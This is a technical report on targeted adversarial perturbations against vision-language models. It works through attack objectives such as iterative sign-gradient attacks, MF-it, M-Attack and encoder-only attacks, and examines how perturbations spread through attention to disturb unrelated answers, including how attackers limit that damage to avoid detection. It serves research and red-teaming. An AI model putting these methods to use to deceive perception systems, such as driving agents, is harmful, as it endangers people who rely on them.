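# Collateral damage in targeted adversarial attacks on images: how perturbations alter content unrelated to the target

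## What a targeted attack should change and what it should leave alone

A targeted adversarial attack on an image is a small, deliberate change to its pixel values that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, which return one label per picture. Many now study them on vision-language models (VLMs), which can answer text questions about anything in a picture. *Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of books, alphabet blocks, pencils, a drawing and an apple, where the attacker wants the model to identify the apple as a baseball. Under earlier attacks the model reports a baseball, but its answers to other questions about the scene become unnatural. To say correctly what lies below the baseball, the model must still interpret the rest of the scene as it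 did before the attack, which the earlier attacks do not ensure.

Here, collateral damage means a change in the model's output about content the attacker did not mean to alter, such as the books, the blocks or the pencils.

### The perturbation and how an attacker computes it

The change to the image is the perturbation, written $\delta$. A digital colour image usually stores three numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel, and the perturbation adds a small positive or negative amount to each number. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the most the attacker may change any one number. With a budget of 8, a value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. This is a limit on the maximum norm of $\delta$, which is its largest entry, ignoring sign. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out that a maximum-norm limit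 leads to small changes in many values, while a limit on the number of altered values confines the changes to a few.

An untargeted attack looks for any wrong answer. A targeted attack looks for one answer in particular, and under a maximum-norm limit the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta} \; J(x+\delta,\; y_{\text{target}};\; \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

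Here $x$ is the original image, $y_{\text{target}}$ the answer the attacker wants, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, which stay fixed. $J$ is a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to $y_{\text{target}}$. The formula contains the target and the budget but has no term for the books and the blocks.

Making a model give a chosen answer is much harder than just changing its answer. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open VLMs with 1,000 source images, each paired at random with a target image for the targeted attack. At their smallest budget (0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale), targeted attacks succeeded in 2 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model, while untargeted attacks succeeded in at least 93 percent on every model. A second language model judged success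 from one-sentence descriptions, a coarse test that would miss most changes to the details of a scene.

To solve the targeted problem, attackers use the gradient of the loss, which gives for every pixel value the direction in which a small change would raise $J$ and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of each entry. They could do this because the maximum norm limits each pixel value separately, so if the loss is roughly linear near the image, the best move is to change every value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps. For a linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, these changes can add up to a shift of $\epsilon m n$ in the output. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, so changes that are individually invisible can together move the output a long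 way.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned the single large step into many small ones. Their targeted version repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{\, x_t - \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{\text{target}})\big) \big\}$$

The minus sign moves the image towards the target by reducing the loss for that answer. With a step size $\alpha$ of 1, each value changes by at most 1 per step. Clipping then keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of where it began and between 0 and 255. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 8, a value starts at 100, and the gradient lowers it nine times in a row. After eight steps it is 92. The ninth step takes it to 91, and clipping returns it to 92. A value that starts at 250 can fall to 242 but can rise only to 255. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes projected gradient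 descent, a closely related method that adds random starting points, as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

All of this requires a gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's parameters and computes the gradient directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on an open surrogate model and then tries the image on the victim. This can work because an image built to fool one classifier often fools another, as Kurakin and colleagues recount from earlier research. VLMs also allow an intermediate attack that uses only the vision encoder. Zini and colleagues assume this level of access on the grounds that the developers of many competitive VLMs publish them openly and that a perturbation made for one encoder threatens every system built on it.

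### From pixels to an answer

A typical VLM has three parts. The vision encoder turns the image into vectors, the projector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

The encoder cuts the image into small squares and computes a vector for each one, called a patch token. It also computes one summary vector for the whole image, the CLS token. A widely used version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts them into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. That makes 24 rows of 24 squares, so 576 patch tokens and one CLS token. *ADVEDM* (2025), a paper on attacks against VLMs that control cars and robot arms, treats the CLS token as the carrier of overall meaning and the patch tokens as carriers of local meaning. This is useful but only a first approximation, because the encoder's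 attention layers mix information between patches.

Projectors come in two main designs. A linear projector, as in the LLaVA models, maps the visual features directly into the space of the language model's word vectors and keeps the spatial layout of the patches. A Q-Former, as in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, summarises the image instead. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a Q-Former with 32 learned query vectors, each of which gathers information from across the image and produces one query output. The language model therefore receives 32 vectors instead of several hundred.

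The user's question joins the visual vectors only after the encoder has processed the image. The encoder therefore produces the same patch tokens whether the user asks about the apple or the pencils, and a perturbation that distorts those tokens is present in every later conversation about the picture.

### One label against many questions

Collateral damage hardly comes up in attacks on image classifiers. Jang and colleagues note that an attack on a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, only needs to change "cat" to "dog". The perturbation may also have distorted the classifier's internal representation of the sofa behind the cat, but this wouldn't be visible in the output, which is only a label.

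Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-Attack* that a classifier's well-defined task gives the attacker a well-defined goal, whereas a general-purpose VLM has no clear task boundary. Attackers of VLMs have mostly responded by trying to shift the meaning of the whole image. When Nie and colleagues tested existing methods on changing a single concept, such as turning a banana into an apple, success rates were low.

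### Pixels, features and answers

In this report, only a change in the model's answers counts as collateral damage, not a change in pixels outside the target or in the model's internal features.

A maximum-norm attack normally alters the whole picture, the books as well as the apple. Kurakin and colleagues contrast their own attack, which may change every pixel slightly, with one on face recognition that changes only the pixels on a pair of glasses frames, but by a large amount. The location of the altered pixels is a poor guide to which answers will become wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that random noise often has essentially no effect on a model, because the effects of its small changes tend to cancel, so a model can still answer correctly about a picture covered in noise. Conversely, a carefully computed pattern on the apple alone may alter the features of its neighbours through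 the encoder's attention layers.

Features are closer to the answers but not identical to them. The patch tokens over the books can change somewhat before the language model outputs a different word. Attack designers often constrain features anyway, because features take little compute to obtain and have usable gradients. The features then serve as a proxy for the answers, and how good a proxy they are should be tested.

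A difference between the model's answers about the original and attacked images counts as collateral damage only if the correct answer does not depend on the target. Errors the model already made on the original do not count. If the apple has become a baseball, the answer to "Is there any fruit in the picture?" should change, even though the question never mentions the apple.

An attack can also fail to change the target fully, which is a separate failure from collateral damage. Jang and colleagues give examples of both from LLaVA 1.5. In one, the attacker wanted the model to identify a man's phone as boxing gloves, but the output still described him as focused on the phone, so the substitution was incomplete. In another, the attacker wanted the model to identify a printed number 31 as a safety helmet. The output included the helmet but also wrongly described a person's head beneath it, which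 is collateral damage.

### Who wants the damage kept small

An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has an obvious reason to limit collateral damage. Cao and colleagues describe a street scene in which the attacker changes the model's answer about the colour of a pedestrian's coat. If the model also starts to misdescribe the road, that error reveals the attack. In systems that act on what they see, collateral damage can also make the attack fail. *ADVEDM* describes agents that reason step by step from the perceived scene and a fixed description of the task. When the attack replaces most of the scene, what the agent perceives conflicts with the task description, so it stops reasoning and returns something like an error report. By contrast, a driving system that misses one pedestrian but sees everything else correctly will keep driving.

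Some people would use the same techniques to protect their privacy. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) hide a chosen region of a photograph from VLMs in *VIP*, while aiming to keep answers about everything else accurate. They argue that blurring or masking works for a fully private image but is impractical when a particular group of people still needs to read it. Their main experiments set no fixed perturbation budget and require only that there be little visible disruption. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) warns that when an object is hidden, the language model may invent something in its place. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (2026) also asks that the image stay useful to legitimate users.

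An evaluator testing whether a model can be fooled about traffic lights learns little from an image in which the attack also altered the cars and the weather, because any of these changes could have caused the wrong answer.

None of these concerns applies to a global attack, which tries to make the model read the whole image as something else. Cao and colleagues show one in which a picture of a black rocking chair with a fur blanket yields a caption about people playing frisbee in the water. The caption leaves out the chair and the blanket, as the attacker intended. The attack in *Attention Hijacking* (2026) goes further. It aims to make the model give a single target response to many different questions about the same image, so a correct answer to an unrelated question counts as a failure.

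A fine-grained attack tries to change one object or attribute and leave the rest as it was. *ADVEDM* writes this down formally. Let $D_i$ be the part of the model's output that concerns object $i$ in the original image, $D'_i$ the same part after the attack, and $t$ the target object. The attacker then solves

$$\min \; \text{Sim}(D'_t, D_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Sim}(D'_i, D_i) > \tau \;\; \text{for all } i \neq t$$

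where $\text{Sim}$ measures similarity of meaning and $\tau$ is the least similarity that the attacker will accept for everything else. The attacker must also keep the perturbation small, though *ADVEDM* limits its overall Euclidean length and not its largest entry. As written, the definition asks only that the account of the target should change. A targeted version would ask for a particular new account.

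How to read a result depends on which of these aims the attack has. *ADVEDM* tested two established global methods, MF-it and MF-ii, on image descriptions from five VLMs. MF-it matches the attacked image to a target text, and MF-ii matches it to a target image. Their average attack success rates were 83.1 and 85.2 percent, higher than the 76.8 percent of *ADVEDM*'s own method for removing an object. Their semantic preservation rates, meant to measure how much of the remaining content survives, were 14.8 and 11.3 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for the removal method. The low preservation rates show that MF-it and MF-ii are poorly suited to a fine-grained task, but this is not a flaw in a global attack, which isn't designed to preserve the remaining content.

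## Why optimising for the target alone disturbs other content

An attack controls only what its loss measures. In the picture with the apple, suppose that two perturbations bring the model equally close to answering "baseball", but one leaves the model's answers about the pencils unchanged while the other makes them wrong. Both have the same loss, so nothing in the computation favours the harmless one.

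A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels stores 150,528 values, and the loss reduces them to a single number. For very small changes to the image, the loss changes only with movement along the gradient. Movement in the other 150,527 independent directions, perpendicular to the gradient, leaves the loss unchanged, even if it alters the model's other answers.

### Matching one summary vector

The global attacks MF-it and MF-ii come from Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. MF-it solves

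$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; f(x+\delta)^\top g(c_{\text{tar}})$$

where $f$ gives the image encoder's summary vector and $g$ gives a text encoder's vector for the target sentence $c_{\text{tar}}$. In a pair of encoders such as CLIP's, an image and a caption that fit together have similar vectors, so a larger product means a closer match. MF-ii compares the attacked image with a picture instead:

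$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; f(x+\delta)^\top f(h(c_{\text{tar}}))$$

Here $h$ is an image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, that turns the target sentence into an image. Zhao and colleagues proposed this version because earlier research suggested that VLMs may treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, which would make image-text similarity an unreliable guide. They ran both attacks for 100 steps with a budget of 8.

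A high score on such a loss may not carry over to other models. On one CLIP surrogate, images attacked with MF-it reached a similarity of 0.570 to the target sentence, while generated pictures of the target averaged 0.313. But when BLIP-2 described the attacked images, the descriptions had a similarity to the target of 0.483 under MF-it and 0.543 under MF-ii, compared with 0.452 for unattacked images. Zhao and colleagues suspect that MF-it overfits to the surrogate.

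Another problem with using MF-ii for fine-grained attacks is that the reference picture's summary vector also covers its background. If the reference shows a baseball on grass, the match can improve when the model describes grass instead of books. The attacker is then optimising for some of the collateral damage, unless the reference happens to show the same books.

*Chain of Attack* goes further and pushes the image away from its original content. Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Attack*, combine the image's vector with the vector of a caption:

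$$F_{\text{adv}} = \alpha \, E_v(I_{\text{adv}}) + (1-\alpha)\, E_t(T_{\text{adv}})$$

$E_v$ and $E_t$ are the surrogate's image and text encoders, $I_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image, and $T_{\text{adv}}$ is a caption that a public captioning model writes for it afresh at every step. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two. Apart from a margin constant, the attack then maximises

$$\text{sim}(F_{\text{ref}}, F_{\text{adv}}) - \beta \, \text{sim}(F, F_{\text{adv}}), \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

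where $F_{\text{ref}}$ combines the target image and text in the same way, and $F$ combines the original image and its caption. $F$ summarises everything in the original, including the books and the pencils, so the second term lowers the objective whenever the attacked image still resembles the original. Adding this contrastive objective raised the attack success rate on the model UniDiffuser from 91.7 to 94.2 percent. That rate gives partial credit: a caption unrelated to the original image earns half a point even if it doesn't match the target. The score therefore rewards the loss of original content directly, which is reasonable for a global attack.

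### More recent objectives

M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced, compares pieces of images. At each step it takes a random crop of the attacked image, enlarges it to full size, and increases

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\!\big(f_j(\text{crop}(x+\delta)),\; f_j(\text{crop}(x_{\text{tar}}))\big)$$

The sum runs over $m$ surrogate encoders (three versions of CLIP in the main experiments), and $x_{\text{tar}}$ is the target image, which the attacker can also use uncropped. The attack is not confined to one part of the picture, although Li and colleagues call the method local matching. Each crop covers between half and all of the picture, and over 300 steps the crops reach practically every part of it. The loss pulls whatever a crop contains towards the target.

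With a perturbation budget of 16, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 95 percent of 100 images, compared with 2 percent for the attack of Zhao and colleagues. An attack counted as a success if a language model, told to ignore fine-grained details, rated the similarity between GPT-4o's captions for the attacked image and the target image above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a second test, only 13 percent of the descriptions matched every keyword for the target. Neither test measures whether any content from the original image survives.

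The attack by Zini and colleagues, from August 2026, has an even simpler objective, which is to minimise the mean squared error between the vision encoder's outputs for the attacked image and a target image. Attacking only the encoder is appealing because it takes less compute. The encoder holds between 1.6 and 18 percent of the parameters of the four models they attacked. On Qwen2.5-VL, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. But the encoder never receives the user's question, so a loss computed on its output cannot include the answer to any question about the pencils. Such a loss could include features that stand in for those answers, but Zini and colleagues' loss does not include them.

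Cao and colleagues say such attacks are coarse because they match global vectors, which risks changing unrelated regions. This is probably right for the attacks above, but a loss on a single answer about a single object can also disturb other answers, partly because of how the attacker uses the budget.

### Why nearly every pixel moves

For small perturbations, the sign rule of Goodfellow and colleagues solves a linear programme, which *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) writes out in its general form:

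$$\max_{\delta} \sum_i g_i \delta_i \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta_i = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(g_i)$$

The weight $g_i$ is the rate at which the target's score rises with value $i$. A value with a weight of 0.01 changes by the full $\epsilon$, just like a value with a weight of 10, but raises the target's score only a thousandth as much.

The solution lies at a corner of the box of permitted perturbations, where every value has moved as far as it can. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) found that projected gradient descent on image classifiers also ends mostly at corners. Attacks on VLMs don't always go that far. A budget of 16 lets each value change by up to about 0.063 on a scale of 0 to 1. Li and colleagues measured an average change of 0.030 for M-Attack, 0.034 to 0.036 for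 the attack of Zhao and colleagues, and 0.059 for SSA-CWA, another earlier method. The lower averages are probably due to the gradient changing sign during the run, so that later steps undo earlier ones. Even so, very little of the image stays unchanged. In failed attacks by earlier methods, Li and colleagues found that the changes were spread almost evenly over the permitted range. An even spread would leave only about 3 percent of values unchanged after rounding.

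The sign rule comes from limiting the perturbation's maximum norm. Limiting its Euclidean length instead leads to a step along the gradient itself (*Parseval Networks*, 2017), so values that barely help the target barely change. Some papers are unclear about which step they use. Zini and colleagues name a signed method in their text, but their printed algorithm subtracts the plain gradient. The main formula in *Chain of Attack* also omits the sign function, but the paper's sample code includes it.

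Changing every pixel does little harm by itself. If an unrelated answer has weights $u_i$, the attack shifts its score by $\epsilon \sum_i u_i \, \text{sign}(g_i)$. When the signs of $u_i$ and $g_i$ agree only as often as they would by chance, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of values. For 150,528 values of similar weight, the shift would be around 388 times the effect of a single value, compared with 150,528 times if all the signs agreed. Serious damage requires the weights of the target and unrelated answers to be correlated, which can happen because both answers depend on features that the encoder computes from the whole picture.

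### Four pixels

In a small example where the weights do line up, a picture has four pixels with one value each. Pixels 1 and 2 show the target, pixels 3 and 4 show the background, and the budget is 1. The target score measures progress towards the attacker's answer. The unrelated score measures how much a wrong colour for the pencils gains relative to the right one.

| | Pixel 1 (target) | Pixel 2 (target) | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Shift in target score | Shift in unrelated score |
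|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for the target | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | | |
| Weights for the unrelated answer | 2 | 1 | 2 | −3 | | |
| Plain attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 6 | 8 |
| Attack on pixels 1 and 2 only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Best attack with the unrelated score fixed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Best attack with both restrictions | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The plain attack follows the signs of the target weights and raises the target score by 6 points. It also shifts the unrelated score by 8 points, which here is the largest shift that any perturbation within this budget could cause. The background pixels contribute only 1 of the 6 points on the target, but 5 of the 8 points on the unrelated score.

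The attacker can find the best attack by starting from the plain one and undoing the damage with the least loss on the target. Moving pixel 4 from −1 to 1 loses 1 point on the target and removes 6 points of damage. Moving pixel 3 from 1 to 0 loses another half point and removes the last 2 points of damage, which leaves 4.5 of the original 6 points on the target. Using pixel 1 instead would lose 1.5 points on the target for every point of damage removed, compared with a sixth of a point for pixel 4.

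An attack can therefore succeed on the target without this damage. In this example, a perturbation could achieve three quarters of the gain without affecting the unrelated answer, but the plain attack's objective has no term that favours such a perturbation.

The damage also depends on the choice of norm. If the attacker instead limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 2, the length of the plain attack, the best perturbation is proportional to the target weights. It moves the target score by about 7.3 and still moves the unrelated score by about 5.7. The damage falls relative to the gain because pixels 3 and 4 hardly change.

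### The limits of a pixel mask

An obvious remedy is a mask, which forbids any change outside the target. In the example, the attack then loses 1 point on the target, and the damage falls from 8 to 3. The mask does not fully protect the unrelated answer, because that answer also depends on pixels 1 and 2, which the attack can still change.

A mask isn't necessary to keep the unrelated score fixed either. The attack that leaves this score unchanged alters pixel 4 by the full budget, in the direction that hurts the target, which offsets the damage from pixels 1 and 2. A mask prevents this compensation, so an attacker who keeps to the mask and also holds the unrelated score fixed can gain only 0.5 on the target, a ninth of what is possible when the background may change.

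A mask can make the collateral damage worse. If the weights for the unrelated answer were (2, 1, −2, 1), the effects of the plain attack would cancel and the unrelated score would not change. With a mask freezing the background pixels, the score would change by 3.

Masking also makes the attack much weaker. If the target fills a tenth of the picture and the weights are of similar size everywhere, a masked attack with the same budget can move the target's score only a tenth as far. The attacker can make up for this with a larger budget, but that makes the change more visible.

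Some attackers instead use masks to make the perturbation less noticeable to people. Li and colleagues describe one such attack, AdvDiffVLM, which places its perturbation in visually unimportant areas. This may push the changes into background that a fine-grained attacker would want the model to keep reading correctly.

### What the linear model leaves out

The example treats the weights as fixed, but in a real network they change with the image, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others. *Parseval Networks* notes that the attacker's full problem is non-convex and that the linear version is a first-order approximation. An attacker who wants to hold an answer fixed would have to recompute that answer's weights along with the target's at every step, and the answer could still drift between steps.

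The example tracks scores, but the answer itself changes only when another answer's score overtakes it. If the right colour for the pencils starts with a lead of 5, the masked attack's shift of 3 leaves the answer correct, while the plain attack's shift of 8 makes it wrong. An attacker can therefore tolerate some movement in the scores, though answers with a narrow lead will flip after a small shift.

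The example also has only one unrelated answer. Each further answer to preserve adds one equation, and a perturbation with 150,528 pixel values can satisfy many of them. The harder problem is that nobody can list every question a user might ask about a picture, so any loss with a preservation term has to use a sample of questions or features that stand in for them.

Finally, the weights belong to the surrogate, the model on which the attacker computes the perturbation. In a transfer attack the victim's weights will differ, and compensation depends on a precise balance. If the victim's weight for pixel 4 were −2 instead of −3, the attack that causes no damage on the surrogate would shift the victim's unrelated score by 1.

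## How a change in one region spreads through the model

The four-pixel example assumed that an answer about the pencils depends partly on pixels that show the apple. VLMs have this dependence because the vision encoder, the language model and, in many VLMs, the projector combine information from different parts of the picture.

### Attention between two patches

At each attention layer, the encoder computes three vectors for every patch token: a query, a key and a value. The output for patch $i$ is a weighted average of the values of all the patches:

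$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ is the query of patch $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of patch $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a query. Patches whose keys match the query well get more weight. The weights are always positive and add up to 1 for each output.

Suppose patch 1 shows the apple, patch 2 shows the pencils, and each patch's value is a single number, 2 for the apple and 5 for the pencils. The pencil patch places a weight of 0.3 on the apple and 0.7 on itself, so its output is $0.3 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 5 = 4.1$. If an attacker changes only the apple's pixels and raises the apple's value from 2 to 6, the pencil patch's output becomes $0.3 \times 6 + 0.7 \times 5 = 5.3$, even though the pencils' pixels haven't changed.

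The attack can also change the apple's key, and with it the weights. If the new key raises the weight on the apple from 0.3 to 0.6, the output for the pencils becomes $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 5 = 5.6$. In general,

$$\Delta y_2 = a_{21}\,\Delta v_1 + \Delta a_{21}\,(v_1' - v_2)$$

where $v_1'$ is the apple's new value. The first term (1.2 in the example) comes from the apple's new content at the old weight, and the second (0.3) comes from the change in weight.

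Each additional layer spreads the change further. Suppose the apple patch places 0.8 of its weight on itself and 0.2 on the pencils, and all the weights stay at their original values. After one layer, the apple's output moves by 3.2 and the pencils' by 1.2. If a second layer mixes these outputs in the same way, the apple's shift falls to 2.8 and the pencils' rises to 1.8. A real encoder also adds each patch's earlier vector back after every attention step, which helps keep the patches distinct.

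A real encoder has many more patches. If a patch in CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels spread its attention evenly over all 577 tokens, a single altered patch would receive less than 0.2 percent of it. An apple that fills a tenth of the picture covers about 58 patches, which together would receive about 10 percent. Changes can also spread through the CLS token, which gathers information from every patch in one layer and passes it to every patch in the next. In principle, any change reaches every patch within a layer, but the trained weights determine whether the effect is large enough to change an answer.

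### Patch features in CLIP

Nie and colleagues argue that patch tokens in CLIP-L/14 at 336 pixels, the vision encoder LLaVA uses, are semantically entangled, meaning that each carries content from the whole image along with its own. When they plotted the attention of randomly selected patches, the weights spread over large areas unrelated to the patch.

Nie and colleagues then compared channels, the individual positions in a token's vector. On average, a few channels in the patch tokens had much higher values than the rest, and the pattern across channels correlated with that of the CLS token. Since the CLS token summarises the image, they infer that these channels carry global content. The same channels were much less prominent in the value features of the last attention layer.

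The patch tokens with the highest values on these channels also had the largest norm, or vector length. This links the diagnosis to *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023), which studied unusually high-norm patch tokens in large vision transformers, the family of models that includes CLIP's encoder. Darcet and colleagues picked a single high-norm or normal token at random from an image and tested how well it predicted the class of the whole image. The high-norm tokens were much more accurate. They hypothesise that large, well-trained models learn to recognise patches that add little information and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. In doing so, the model discards some of the local information.

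*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) finds that high-norm tokens tend to appear in plain areas, such as a uniform background, and traces them to a small set of neurons. It also gives VLMs an extra token, called a register, to hold the global information instead, which improved the match between the models' text and the relevant regions of the image. There is no natural threshold for a high norm. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2 percent of tokens in each model as outliers, even if those tokens do nothing special.

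If CLIP works this way, the tokens for a blank wall behind the apple may hold a summary of the scene. A change to the apple could then alter those tokens, and a change to the wall could alter the model's output about the apple. This is an inference from unattacked images, but it would help explain why attacks on backgrounds can work.

### How strong the diagnosis is

Nie and colleagues also measured the entropy of the features at each layer. For a feature map $X$ with $n$ entries, they compute

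$$H(X) = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{X_i}}{\sum_m e^{X_m}}$$

The result is close to 1 when all entries are similar and falls when a few dominate. The entropy of the patch features dropped sharply in the middle layers. The entropy of the value features stayed high, which Nie and colleagues interpret as a sign of richer local information.

High entropy is weak evidence for that. A feature map with the same number in every entry would have an entropy of exactly 1 and contain no information about the picture. The exponential also makes the measure very sensitive to extreme entries. A layer with 576 patches and 1,024 channels has 589,824 entries. If one entry is 13.3 and the rest are 0, that entry takes half of the total probability, and entropy falls from 1 to about 0.55. Nie and colleagues found that the largest values in the patch features appear in the same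 middle layers. The drop in entropy is therefore probably another sign of the dominant channels and adds little independent evidence of mixing.

In a more direct comparison with text, they measured the cosine similarity between the features at each position and the words "dog" and "horse". The highest similarity among the value features was 0.28 for "dog" and 0.33 for "horse", compared with 0.22 and 0.25 among the patch features. Mapped onto the image, the value features showed the animals clearly, while the patch features looked chaotic.

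These numbers are peaks from an illustration, so they don't show how much the gap varies between images. The gap could also come from how CLIP is trained. Training compares captions only with the CLS token. The last attention layer updates that token from the value features, but the training loss never uses the layer's outputs for the patches. The value features could therefore match words better than the patch outputs do, even if both were equally mixed.

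Value features cannot be free of mixing between patches. The last layer computes each patch's value from that patch's token alone, but the earlier layers have already mixed information from other patches into that token. A change to the apple can therefore affect the values of the patches that show the pencils. Value features avoid only the mixing in the last layer, although the projection that produces them may also suppress some of the global content.

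All of these observations are correlational. To test whether mixing causes collateral damage, a researcher could perturb one object, block attention from other patches to that object's patches, and check whether wrong answers about the rest of the picture become correct again. Nie and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared two attacks that were identical except that one targeted value features and the other patch features. The attack on value features did better on every model, which is good evidence that value features give an attacker better control over the target. But the scores covered only the attacked object, so the experiment doesn't show whether that attack did less damage to answers about other objects.

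### The projector and the language model

A linear projector converts each patch token separately, so it adds no mixing between patches. A Q-Former mixes them again through attention. Each of its learned queries takes the place of $q_i$ in the attention formula, and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. Because the attention weights are positive, every patch contributes to every query output. If a query places 0.9 of its weight on the pencils and 0.1 on the apple, a change of 4 in the apple's value moves the query output by 0.4.

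How much this matters depends on how specialised the queries are. Cao and colleagues emphasise that each query output captures a distinct aspect of the image. In one of their examples, a picture of a house and a boy in a snowsuit, the query output most similar to "snowsuit" drew mainly on the boy's clothing. A change to the house would have little effect on a query like that. But one picture doesn't show how common such specialisation is, and the queries also exchange information with each other.

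*QAVA* (2025), an untargeted attack, provides some evidence that damage at this stage extends beyond one question. It attacks the module that connects vision and language, and computes the perturbation with random questions unrelated to the image. The perturbation still caused wrong answers to questions the attacker did not know in advance. Since the attack was meant to cause wrong answers to all questions, this doesn't show how much damage a targeted attack would cause by accident.

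The language model then generates an answer one word (or part of a word) at a time:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid z, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid z, q, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $z$ stands for the visual vectors, $q$ for the question and $w_t$ for the word at position $t$. Each word depends on the words before it, so one wrong word makes related wrong words more likely.

This may explain why LLaVA 1.5 mentioned a head in the example from Jang and colleagues, where the attack turned a printed number into a safety helmet. The language model may have added the head because helmets usually appear on heads. Alternatively, the perturbation may have made the visual vectors resemble those of a head. In the first case, even a perturbation that changed only the number's features could have caused the same error.

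Replacing the number with an ordinary, unperturbed picture of a helmet could help separate these explanations. If the model's output still included a head, its learned association between helmets and heads would be enough to explain the error. If the output included only the helmet, the perturbation would be the more likely cause.

A model's learned associations between questions and answers can also make an attack harder. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* that attackers have difficulty getting a model to give an answer that doesn't fit the question. The same effect might protect some unrelated answers. A model may still answer that the grass is green after the features over the grass have changed, but it has no such association for the colour of a pencil.

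### Effects far from the altered pixels

Before VLMs were common, researchers measured influence at a distance in segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) altered only static areas of street scenes, such as roads and buildings, to try to make the network label moving objects, such as cars, as background. They then repeated the attack with a minimum distance between the altered pixels and any moving object. The images measured 512 by 1,024 pixels. The table shows the share of the objects' pixels that received the attacker's label under a maximum-norm limit on the perturbation.

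| Network | How it gathers context | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Limited area around each pixel | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | Convolutions with gaps, to cover a wider area | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | Attention | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | Pooling over regions of several sizes | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | Learned links between all positions | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

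The attack stopped once it reached 90 percent, which caps the figures at that level. A larger minimum distance also leaves fewer pixels to alter, which may account for part of the decline. The differences between networks are more informative because FCN, DANet, PSPNet and PSANet share a backbone, so comparing them comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the parts that gather context. This comparison is better causal evidence than the observations on CLIP, although the four networks are older and perform a different task.

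In another experiment, Nakka and Salzmann placed a single fixed patch covering 2.3 percent of the area at the centre of every image. The patch changed the labels that PSANet assigned to 60 percent of pixels, compared with 11 percent for PSPNet and 4 percent for FCN. The damage stayed within the attacked area in FCN but reached distant regions in PSANet and PSPNet.

In both experiments, the attacker intended to cause distant errors. The experiments show that a local change can have remote effects, but an attack aimed at one object might produce far fewer of them by accident. Distant effects can also be selective. The street-scene attack's objective included a term to keep all other labels unchanged, and areas outside the target kept their labels more than 98 percent of the time.

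In more recent work on VLMs, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026, *XSPA*) altered only the pixels on two thin crossing lines, 1,532 in total, or about 1.04 percent of a 384 by 384 image. On 300 photographs, the attack reduced the classification accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 from 93 to about 41 percent and that of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from 97 to 30 percent. They also tested captioning and question answering on six VLMs, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found that caption consistency fell by up to 58.6 points and answer correctness by up to 44.25 points.

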